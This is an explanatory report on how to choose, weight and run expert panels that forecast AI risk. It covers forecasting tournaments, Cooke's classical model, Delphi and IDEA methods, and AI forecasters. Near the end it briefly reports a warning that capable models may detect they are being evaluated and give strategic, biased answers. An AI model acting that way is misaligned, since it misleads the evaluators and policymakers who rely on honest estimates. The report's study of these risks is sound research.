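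| | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a result favours one forecaster over another. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios and get about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. Someone who started at 50-50 on which group understood AI progress better would then be more than 98% confident that it was the experts.

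But the four results are not independent. Language models improved faster than expected, and anyone who failed to foresee that would have got all four questions wrong. If the results amount to a single surprise, they should count once, at the typical ratio of about 3 to 1, and the same undecided person ends up only 75% confident. The right figure is in between, probably towards the lower end. Both groups also forecast poorly. If we treat each result as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, where lower is better and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

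Some of the experts' advantage on AI may have come from enthusiasm for new technology rather than from knowing how models work. The experts were more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

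In another contest, forecasters did better than experts. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and they guessed too low. Their forecasts in a follow-up for 2023 were also too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress by even more.

Accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent difference in their views about 2100. Karger had expected a muddled result. Predicting next year's test scores involves one narrow trend, but the risk of extinction also depends on how governments and economies respond over decades. An organiser therefore cannot decide between the 3% and 0.38% estimates by checking who predicted the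 benchmarks best.

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's answers, give only weak support to the sceptics. Among the top fifth of scorers, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% and the experts' was 0.24%. However, only five experts were in that group, and the superforecasters scored higher because they predicted other superforecasters well, and these belong to a small community whose members often talk to each other. The next real test comes in 2030, when one of the questions due is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

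### AI and biological risk

Some questions about AI risk need two kinds of subject knowledge, and few people have both. In 2025 the institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about whether AI models could make a human-caused epidemic more likely. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That median rose to 1.5% when the specialists had to suppose that models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

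Both groups expected models to need years to match the virologists, but models had already done it. By the specialists' own reasoning, their estimate for current conditions should therefore have been much closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. They may have been right about the biology, but they were wrong about what AI could already do, which virologists have no particular reason to follow. An organiser could easily have corrected this mistake by looking up recent test results, or running the test, before sending out the questionnaire.

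A later comparison provides more direct evidence against the specialists. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial of how much access to language models helps people with laboratory work, and the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of the result. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology, according to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*. That may be because virologists rarely see how much a chatbot helps someone else in a laboratory, so their work gives them little practice at predicting it.

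After seeing the trial's result, most of the forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved noticeably closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts, whereas months of argument in the tournament had hardly any effect. This time the forecasters had a new experimental result, and they had largely agreed on what such a result would mean. They thought the risk of an outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial found that models made people five times as successful.

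### A year of forecasts by people who follow AI closely

The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict what would happen in AI during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers with the survey's organisers. Almost three-quarters of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

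On most of the benchmarks, their median forecasts were good:

| Benchmark | Score before the forecasts | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
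| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less bold than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the score to 24% at about the time of the survey. On Cybench, some respondents wrongly expected companies to withhold high scores that might alarm people, and others had not looked at the trend.

Respondents were much worse at predicting revenue than model scores, and they also misjudged public opinion. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had supplied an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have taken it to $19.2 billion at most from the correct starting figure, and it grew almost fivefold.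 On public opinion, their forecast was too high. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high", but OpenAI did raise it. Because OpenAI rates its own models, the respondents had to predict the company's decision as well as the danger. One of the four risk questions became unanswerable when OpenAI dropped the category it covered.

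The survey had no comparison group of generalists, so it cannot show that working in AI helped. It does show that people who follow benchmarks can predict results on them fairly well a year ahead. As in the tournament, short-term accuracy had little to do with longer-term views, and people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected them later.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

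The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has surveyed specialists, superforecasters and the public since June 2025. The organisers chose the kind of experts policymakers would consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three waves, with 339 experts. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress. Both groups expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave a 23% chance to the panel's "rapid" scenario for 2030. However, the organisers had asked what panellists would say in 2030, and the institute had to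 correct its first account of what the answers meant in *Introducing LEAP*.

In 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best AI model to score 75% on Tiers 1 to 3 of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by 2030, and 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90%, which the panel defined as saturation. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). This score does not settle the panel's question directly, because the question was about the easier tiers, but a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems should be able to pass 75% on the others. The minority who expected saturation by 2030 will probably be right.

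The panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, of which people had solved one by 2025. Bazir's summary of the panel's results puts the experts' figure for 2030 at 20%. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI in November 2026. This appears to meet the forecast's wording, which requires only one problem and counts substantial assistance from AI.

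The proof is only weak evidence against the experts, because a single event they gave a 20% chance cannot show that they are badly calibrated. The experts also disagreed widely, which the median alone does not show. A quarter of them had put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter below 30%.

The clearest miss came in the fourth wave of the survey, which closed in December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, about five years sooner than predicted, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The score came from only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and a little luck could have changed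 it considerably.

By the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts did on at least one measure. The organisers asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives median dates for AGI, if it arrives this century, of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Both groups had raised their estimates of AI's importance since the first wave, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

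In 2022, by contrast, the superforecasters clearly expected advanced AI later than the experts did. An organiser who recruits superforecasters to balance enthusiastic specialists may therefore be relying on old results. In the newer survey, both groups were still rather cautious about the near future. They expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

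The ninth wave is closer to the concerns of the 2022 tournament. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity, the chances of smaller harms, and the cost of cybercrime (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The questions about smaller harms may be more useful for judging the panel, because some should have answers within a few years.

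### Who becomes an AI risk expert

All these results depend on who agreed to take part. Karger calls the experts in the 2022 tournament a convenience sample. The organisers wrote to universities, companies and think tanks, asked colleagues to pass the invitation on, and chose from about 500 applicants. Around 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. People who already feared AI were probably more likely to study its risks, to hear about the tournament, and to give up months of spare time for it.

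Selection could also have worked in the other direction. Karger suggests that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather spend the time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told him they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong. If both groups lost their most extreme members, the real gap between them is wider than the tournament found.

Self-selection does not explain all the concern among specialists. AI Impacts, a research project, starts its surveys from a list of published AI researchers rather than from people who volunteer for a study of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that roughly 40% of its respondents still saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The same paper reports a separate survey in which the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least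 worried. Learning the arguments may make people more concerned, or people who find the arguments unconvincing may stop reading about them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so an organiser should not assume that a worried specialist is better informed, or that an unworried one has considered the arguments and rejected them.

Researchers who work mostly with people who share their concern may also misjudge how common it is. In the 2022 tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. Participants who gave high figures for AI also often gave high figures for nuclear war and pandemics, which suggests that AI forecasts partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is, a subject on which AI specialists have no special authority.

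The effect of employers' interests is harder to measure. A company benefits if people believe its models will soon be very powerful when it is raising money, or that they are safe when it is facing regulation. An AI safety charity can raise funds more easily when the danger looks serious. The best available check is LEAP, in which Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, few of them statistically significant. This is evidence against a large effect of employment on forecasts of progress, but it is weaker evidence about forecasts of harm, since LEAP's first waves were mainly about AI's capabilities and how widely people would use it.

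Forecasts from AI companies are worth taking seriously because their staff see models months before anyone else does, and outside experts have repeatedly guessed too low. But company staff also have the most to gain from being believed. An organiser can use their knowledge and limit the effect of this conflict of interest by asking them mainly about what models can do, asking all panellists where they work and who funds them, and recalculating the result without each group in turn. Readers of the final report need to know if the median risk estimate halves without the safety researchers or doubles without the company staff.

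## Choosing and weighting the members of an expert panel

Organisers usually choose panel members by reputation. They invite the best-known people in the field, ask them to suggest colleagues, and check everyone's publications and job titles. This works only if well-regarded people give more accurate answers than others.

### Reputation

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested this in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants worked in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health, and ranged from novices to people with decades of experience. After short introductions (about a minute each in some workshops), participants privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and each other to do. They then answered five to ten factual questions, discussed the group's estimates with a facilitator, and answered again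 in private. The correct answers came from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases.

Participants largely agreed on who the best experts were. The correlation between people's scores for themselves and their peers' scores for them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. Peers also gave higher scores to people with more years of experience. But these scores were only weakly related to accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant in any of the workshops, before or after discussion.

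Reputation may still be useful in choosing panel members, since better-regarded people were more accurate after discussion in five of the six workshops. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18, which means that reputation accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The link could be stronger than this, because five or ten questions measure accuracy only roughly. Even so, paying extra for the most eminent person in a field would probably improve accuracy very little. The group's average after discussion was about as accurate as the best-regarded participant, or more so, in every workshop but one, where that person was slightly more accurate.

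Two later studies also found that most credentials do little to predict accuracy. According to *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, title, age and type of employer made no clear difference to the accuracy of 76 people who answered questions about natural resources, though those with at least one publication were somewhat better calibrated. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants judged whether published research findings would hold up if someone repeated the work. Education, publications and experience did not predict accuracy, but numeracy scores predicted it moderately. More accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim was outside their expertise.

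None of these studies concerned AI, but there is no obvious reason to expect reputation to be a better guide to choosing experts in that field. AI researchers usually earn their reputations by building better systems, which gives them little practice at estimating risks. A numeracy test would add only ten minutes to the usual checks.

### A Delphi with 272 specialists

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited experts mainly by credentials. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. Panellists needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and 228 had both.

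The researchers recruited through emails to people in a database they had compiled, nominations by participants, a public sign-up form, and their own professional networks. They invited 826 people through the first two channels, and 163 of those completed the survey. That suggests about 40% of the panel came through the public form or the researchers' professional networks, the channels most likely to attract people who already worry about AI.

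Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but just 34 rated environmental harm. On average, each panellist claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 areas, so calling them all specialists would be an overstatement. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all of them.

For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Panellists made one set of estimates assuming nobody adds new safeguards, and another assuming governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective measures.

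| Risk | Panellists claiming expertise | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Even with safeguards, every risk had at least a 5% chance. Panellists thought that AI users and the general public were most exposed to harm, and that AI developers and governments were most responsible for preventing it.

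These estimates are hard to compare directly with the AI experts' much lower median of 0.35% in the 2022 tournament. A catastrophe there had to kill more than a tenth of humanity, while a $100 billion loss is enough to count as one here. The new figures are also means, which a few very worried panellists can raise.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their panel may be poorly calibrated. The panellists are not forecasters with a track record, people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and specialists may worry most about their own area. The researchers still preferred specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack.

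That is a good reason to trust specialists on which risks are worse than others, but not on whether the chance of catastrophe is 20% or 2%. The design also weakens the ranking, because different people rated each risk, and a risk could rank highly because the people who study it are more pessimistic. The top five risks were also nearly tied, with average severity between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Overreliance on AI came eighth when the whole panel chose their top three concerns from the full list, but only 20th in the severity ratings by people who knew the subject. An organiser who copies this design should also ask everyone to rate the same three or four risks, which would show who tends to give high ratings.

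### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to measure panellists' judgment and give more weight to those who do well. Panellists answer the questions the organiser cares about and seed questions whose answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn. Researchers have used the method to study subjects including volcanoes, ice sheets and food poisoning.

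For each question, a panellist gives three numbers. In the panellist's judgment, the true value should have a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. For example, someone asked how many days intruders went unnoticed at a company might say 3, 20 and 150. The three numbers create four intervals. If the panellist is perfectly calibrated, the true values will fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, or an average of one, nine, nine and one times over 20 seed questions.

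Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula for measuring how far a panellist departs from this pattern. It is equivalent to

T = 2 × Σ nₖ ln(nₖ / eₖ)

where nₖ is the number of true values that fell in interval k and eₖ is the number expected (1, 9, 9 or 1 here). The panellist's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a T at least this large by bad luck. Cooke's method takes that probability from a standard table, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. There are three because once we know three of the counts, the fourth is fixed.

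| | Lowest interval | Second | Third | Highest | T | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 25.2 | 0.000014 |
| Expert C | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 6.1 | 0.10 |

Expert A was perfectly calibrated. Expert B's ranges were much too narrow, as 11 of the 20 true values fell outside them when only two should have. Expert C was mildly overconfident, with six values outside the ranges.

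The method also scores informativeness, because a panellist could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges. This score is higher for panellists who concentrate probability in a small part of the range covered by the whole panel's answers. Each panellist's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by informativeness, and anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions.

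If the three experts were equally informative and there were no cut-off, A would get about 90% of the weight, C about 10% and B about 0.001%. Doubling B's informativeness would make no practical difference. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) explain in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* that this is deliberate, because a narrow range should not make up for being wrong.

### Weighted panels against plain averages

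Cooke's method has usually beaten equal weighting. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison across 45 studies, in which the weighted panel outscored the equally weighted one 44 times and the single best expert 27 times. However, the comparison used Cooke's own scores on the same seed questions that had set the weights, so it was not an independent test of the method.

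A better test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the panel on the rest. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"* reports that Eggstaff and colleagues did this for 62 studies, splitting the questions in every possible way. Weighted panels still did better overall. This answers the objection about reusing questions, but the test again used Cooke's measure of success. Researchers who had used the method in their own work on ice sheets wrote the commentary, so it is not a neutral assessment.

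The method did less well in a study for the World Health Organization of how much disease comes from food. Aspinall and colleagues report that the study used 72 experts in 134 overlapping panels, each with ten to fifteen seed questions. Weighting beat a plain average in 69% of the distinct panels, compared with 97% in an earlier set of 33 studies, although both comparisons tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. Only four of the 72 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistics, compared with 29% of experts in other studies. The researchers attribute the weaker results to having experts answer remotely, without face-to-face interviews, and to the fact that neither the experts nor the interviewers had used the method before. If they are right, spending more on the process might have improved the experts' answers.

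In the WHO results, equally weighted averages were acceptably accurate, but their ranges were wide. Weighting the experts unequally more than doubled the averages' mean informativeness, from 0.52 to 1.14, with a small loss of accuracy. Experts who gave narrower ranges tended to be less accurate, so giving more weight to confident people would have made the panels' estimates worse.

Critics also object that the results depend on which seed questions the organiser chooses. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's point that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weighting avoids.

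The standard formula assumes that the seed questions are independent, but Calleo points out that they often share a cause. This problem is especially serious for AI. The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament shared a cause, and twenty seed questions about next year's benchmark scores would too. In Calleo's simulations, the standard test failed up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have failed 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

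A rough correction is to shrink T in proportion. If the 20 questions in the example count as only 12, Expert B's accuracy score rises from 0.000014 to about 0.002, and Expert C's rises from 0.10 to about 0.30. B still gets almost no weight, but C's weight relative to A triples. Organisers can therefore use seed questions to identify people who are badly overconfident, but the exact weights of everyone else may depend on technical choices. A sensible organiser would publish the weighted and equally weighted results together and, if they differ widely, check which experts account for the difference.

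### Finding seed questions for AI risk

Good seed questions are closely related to the questions the organiser cares about, according to *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*. Ideally, their answers are unknown when the experts respond but become known later, according to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*. It is hard to meet both requirements at once for AI risk. Questions about catastrophe are directly relevant but have no answers to check. Benchmark scores become known quickly, but they cannot show whose estimate of catastrophe to trust, as the last section explained.

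The best candidates are in between. Burgman and colleagues suggest using unpublished data, earlier cases, and data from other places. For a panel on the theft of AI model weights, an organiser could ask:

- In a security firm's unpublished records, how many days did the median intruder go unnoticed?
- What percentage of a company's staff gave away a password in its last internal test?
- How many of 40 hacking tasks did a new model complete in an evaluation that comes out next month?
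- Of the last 30 people whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets for a foreign state, how many were employees of the victim?

The outcomes in these questions have different causes, so a single surprise is unlikely to make all the answers wrong. The questions also test different kinds of knowledge, so the person who does best on intrusions may do badly on AI capabilities. A perfect score would show that someone's ranges are well calibrated on related subjects, which a list of publications does not show, but it would not prove that they can estimate the chance of a theft that has never happened.

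Panellists should answer seed questions during a supervised session, because many of the answers are easy to find online. Staff at AI companies may also have seen unpublished results, so the organiser should ask about that first. Experts may resist a test, but only one of the 124 people at Burgman's workshops refused to share their estimates. Promising to keep individual scores private would probably make well-known researchers more willing to be tested.

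A small project may not be able to find twenty good questions, but five can still reveal serious overconfidence. If the questions are independent, a well-calibrated person has less than a 1% chance of giving 90% ranges that miss the true value on three or more of the five. With so few questions, an organiser should use the results to give the experts feedback before the main questionnaire, and keep their weights equal.

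### People who know both AI and the risk area

Someone who knew both biology and AI might have caught the biosecurity specialists' mistake about what models could already do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants said that people with deep knowledge of both AI and the area at risk are very rare, and thought that meaningful estimates are impossible without them.

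"Impossible" is probably too strong, and it is the participants' opinion, not the result of a test. An organiser can get some of what such a person contributes in other ways, for example by having a virologist and an AI evaluator answer a question together. Combined expertise matters most for questions about how much AI adds to what someone could already do, such as whether it would help an amateur grow a virus. It matters less for questions such as how quickly a virus would spread after release, which an epidemiologist can answer without knowing how the attacker got help. Jackson and colleagues expect knowledge of how AI works in practice to become more common, so the shortage may ease.

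Workshop participants saw superforecasters as a partial substitute for specialists. They doubted whether generalists could judge, for instance, how much a particular AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. The comparisons in the last section gave mixed results.

Superforecasters can also be useful without replacing anyone. In the approach described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), specialists make the estimates after simple calibration exercises, and superforecasters question their reasons during the discussion. A superforecaster might ask a security engineer how often similar attacks have worked before, or why a 30% estimate isn't 10%. For a panel of ten specialists, adding one or two people in this role would be a better use of money than adding more specialists from the same field.

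### AI systems as forecasters

An organiser could also ask AI systems for forecasts, which would be much cheaper than recruiting superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, which the institute runs, compares AI and human forecasts on questions based on regularly updated data, such as share prices, and on market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

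"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data cannot rule out equal accuracy. The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do now. It planned a new round for the autumn of 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated them. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says these forecasters normally work in teams and update often. It also suspects that some AI systems mainly copy market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

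Newer results largely resolve the complaint about old data. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the ten best, so an organiser needs a system with a good record, just as with people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks language models are close to the best humans, though a year earlier he had argued that they could not compete. He works with a company that makes an AI forecasting system.

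The best AI systems are about as good as strong human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. An organiser could reasonably use two or three of them in place of some of the generalists on a panel. Many AI risk questions have no market price for the systems to copy, so the concern about copying matters less, but their success on market questions may not carry over either. Like superforecasters, they have no track record on events decades away.

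### Panels made up of language models

Researchers have also tried replacing the whole panel with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave models five expert roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and ran a Delphi with them. Another model wrote the feedback between rounds.

The researchers first tested the models' estimates on questions with known answers. They showed a panel how various AI agents had scored on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with one score hidden, and asked the panel to estimate the missing score. Two leading models of the time, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about five or six percentage points on average. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, most of this accuracy disappeared, which suggests that the panels had used relevant knowledge rather than just averaging the other scores.

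They then repeated three studies of human experts. In one, human panels had estimated how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with help from AI. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by almost 17. Model panels agreed less with people on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers, and on the distant future. In a study of ice sheets, both model panels' estimates of sea level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human estimate. This gap doesn't show which estimate was right, and agreement with human experts is weak evidence of accuracy when the experts may be wrong.

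Simulated panels are worse at showing how uncertain an estimate is. The models' ranges contained the true benchmark result in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Giving one model five roles also creates little disagreement. In a study of ransomware, the roles differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and only 0.5 after feedback, while different models in the same role still differed by 4.4. An organiser who wants a range of views should use models from several companies and look at their first answers.

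The ransomware study also suggests a safer use for these panels: testing a questionnaire before people see it. Both model panels gave surprisingly low estimates of the ransom that victims would pay. The models' reasoning showed that most had multiplied the typical payment of $550,000 by the 30% of victims who pay, although the question was meant to cover only those who do. Rewording the question removed most of the gap. Human panellists could misread a question in the same way, and asking them again would take much longer.

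Using AI to produce the final estimates of AI risk raises two further problems. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may detect that they are being evaluated and give biased or strategic answers. Policymakers may also trust a simulated panel less than named experts, even if it is equally accurate. An organiser can address the second problem by publishing the human and AI estimates separately, but this does not solve the first, because there are no known answers against which to check estimates of the risks that matter most.

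## Running a structured elicitation

A well-chosen panel can still give poor answers. In ordinary discussion, dominant or dogmatic people may have more influence than knowledgeable ones, as Bolger, Rowe and colleagues explain in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (2023). Group members also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and leave out what only one of them knows. To reduce these problems, structured methods such as the Delphi restrict how panellists communicate. The facilitator enforces these restrictions and makes many small choices that can change the result.

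### A Delphi step by step

The facilitator starts by writing questions that all the panellists will read in the same way. If the question is how likely a foreign state is to "steal a frontier model", one panellist may count a partial copy of the weights and another may not. Their answers could then differ even if they agree about the danger. A trial run with a few people outside the panel should reveal ambiguous wording like this. In the classical Delphi, the first round has no fixed questions. Panellists say which issues matter most and the facilitator builds the questionnaire from their replies, so issues the organiser overlooked are less likely to be left out.

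Panellists then answer alone and explain their answers. They don't know who else is on the panel, so a junior security engineer can contradict a famous professor without worrying about it. Because AI safety is a small field, panellists may recognise each other by their arguments, so the facilitator should remove identifying details from comments before passing them on.

The facilitator then gives panellists feedback, which can consist of individual estimates, summary statistics or arguments, according to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015). Facilitators often also remind panellists of their own earlier answers, because weeks may have passed. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* describes how some facilitators pass on every comment, while others include only those from people with unusually high or low ratings. Controlled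 feedback stops talkative people from dominating, but it gives the facilitator a lot of power. Leaving out one good argument could change the result, and most of the panel would never know. If the facilitator has strong views on AI risk, someone with different views should check the summary against the original comments.

Panellists answer again in private, so they can change their minds without backing down in front of colleagues. From the third round on, the facilitator may ask anyone outside the middle half of the answers to justify their position, according to *The Delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), an online summary of a review of Delphi experiments. This can bring out information that the majority lacks. But it gives extra work only to people who disagree, and they can avoid it most easily by moving towards the middle, so it is fairer to ask everyone for reasons.

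The organiser should decide in advance when to stop. Khodyakov and colleagues mention three stopping rules: stable answers, consensus, or a set number of rounds. Niederberger and Spranger found in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* (2020) that health researchers typically run two or three rounds. For AI risk, stability is a better rule than consensus, because it is useful to know that a panel is still split between 1% and 20% after hearing all the arguments.

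Agreement can also increase without anyone changing their mind. One of the studies in the 2014 summary found that experts with extreme views were more likely to drop out. The facilitator therefore needs to follow up with people who stop responding, and to compare the first and last rounds using only those who completed both.

Finally, the facilitator combines the last set of answers mathematically, so nobody has to negotiate a group answer and stubborn people gain nothing by holding out. Facilitators usually take a plain mean or median, though some organisers use Cooke's weights.

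### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter variant of the Delphi method with a live discussion in the middle. Burgman and colleagues followed much the same sequence in the workshops where they tested experts' reputations.

First, the facilitator explains the question, and each panellist researches and answers it alone. If the answer is a quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. People who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it and give ranges that are too narrow, so this order should reduce overconfidence.

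The facilitator then shows the group all the estimates without names and leads a discussion of why they differ. A good facilitator asks for the strongest reason to go higher and the strongest reason to go lower, checks whether two people have understood the question differently, and does not push for agreement. The group can clear up a misunderstanding in a minute, where a Delphi would need another round. But panellists now hear who is arguing for what, so status matters again, and the facilitator has to draw out the quieter people.

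The second estimates are private, so panellists can reject a persuasive colleague's argument without having to say so. The facilitator then combines these estimates, usually by taking a plain average.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a 2025 paper by researchers at SaferAI, applies IDEA to cyberattacks that use AI. The researchers split the yearly damage into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They first set a baseline for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how the factors would change if an AI model reached a given level on, for example, a test of hacking ability. Suppose ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage, for a yearly total of $20 million. If AI raises the success rate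 to 8%, the total rises to $32 million.

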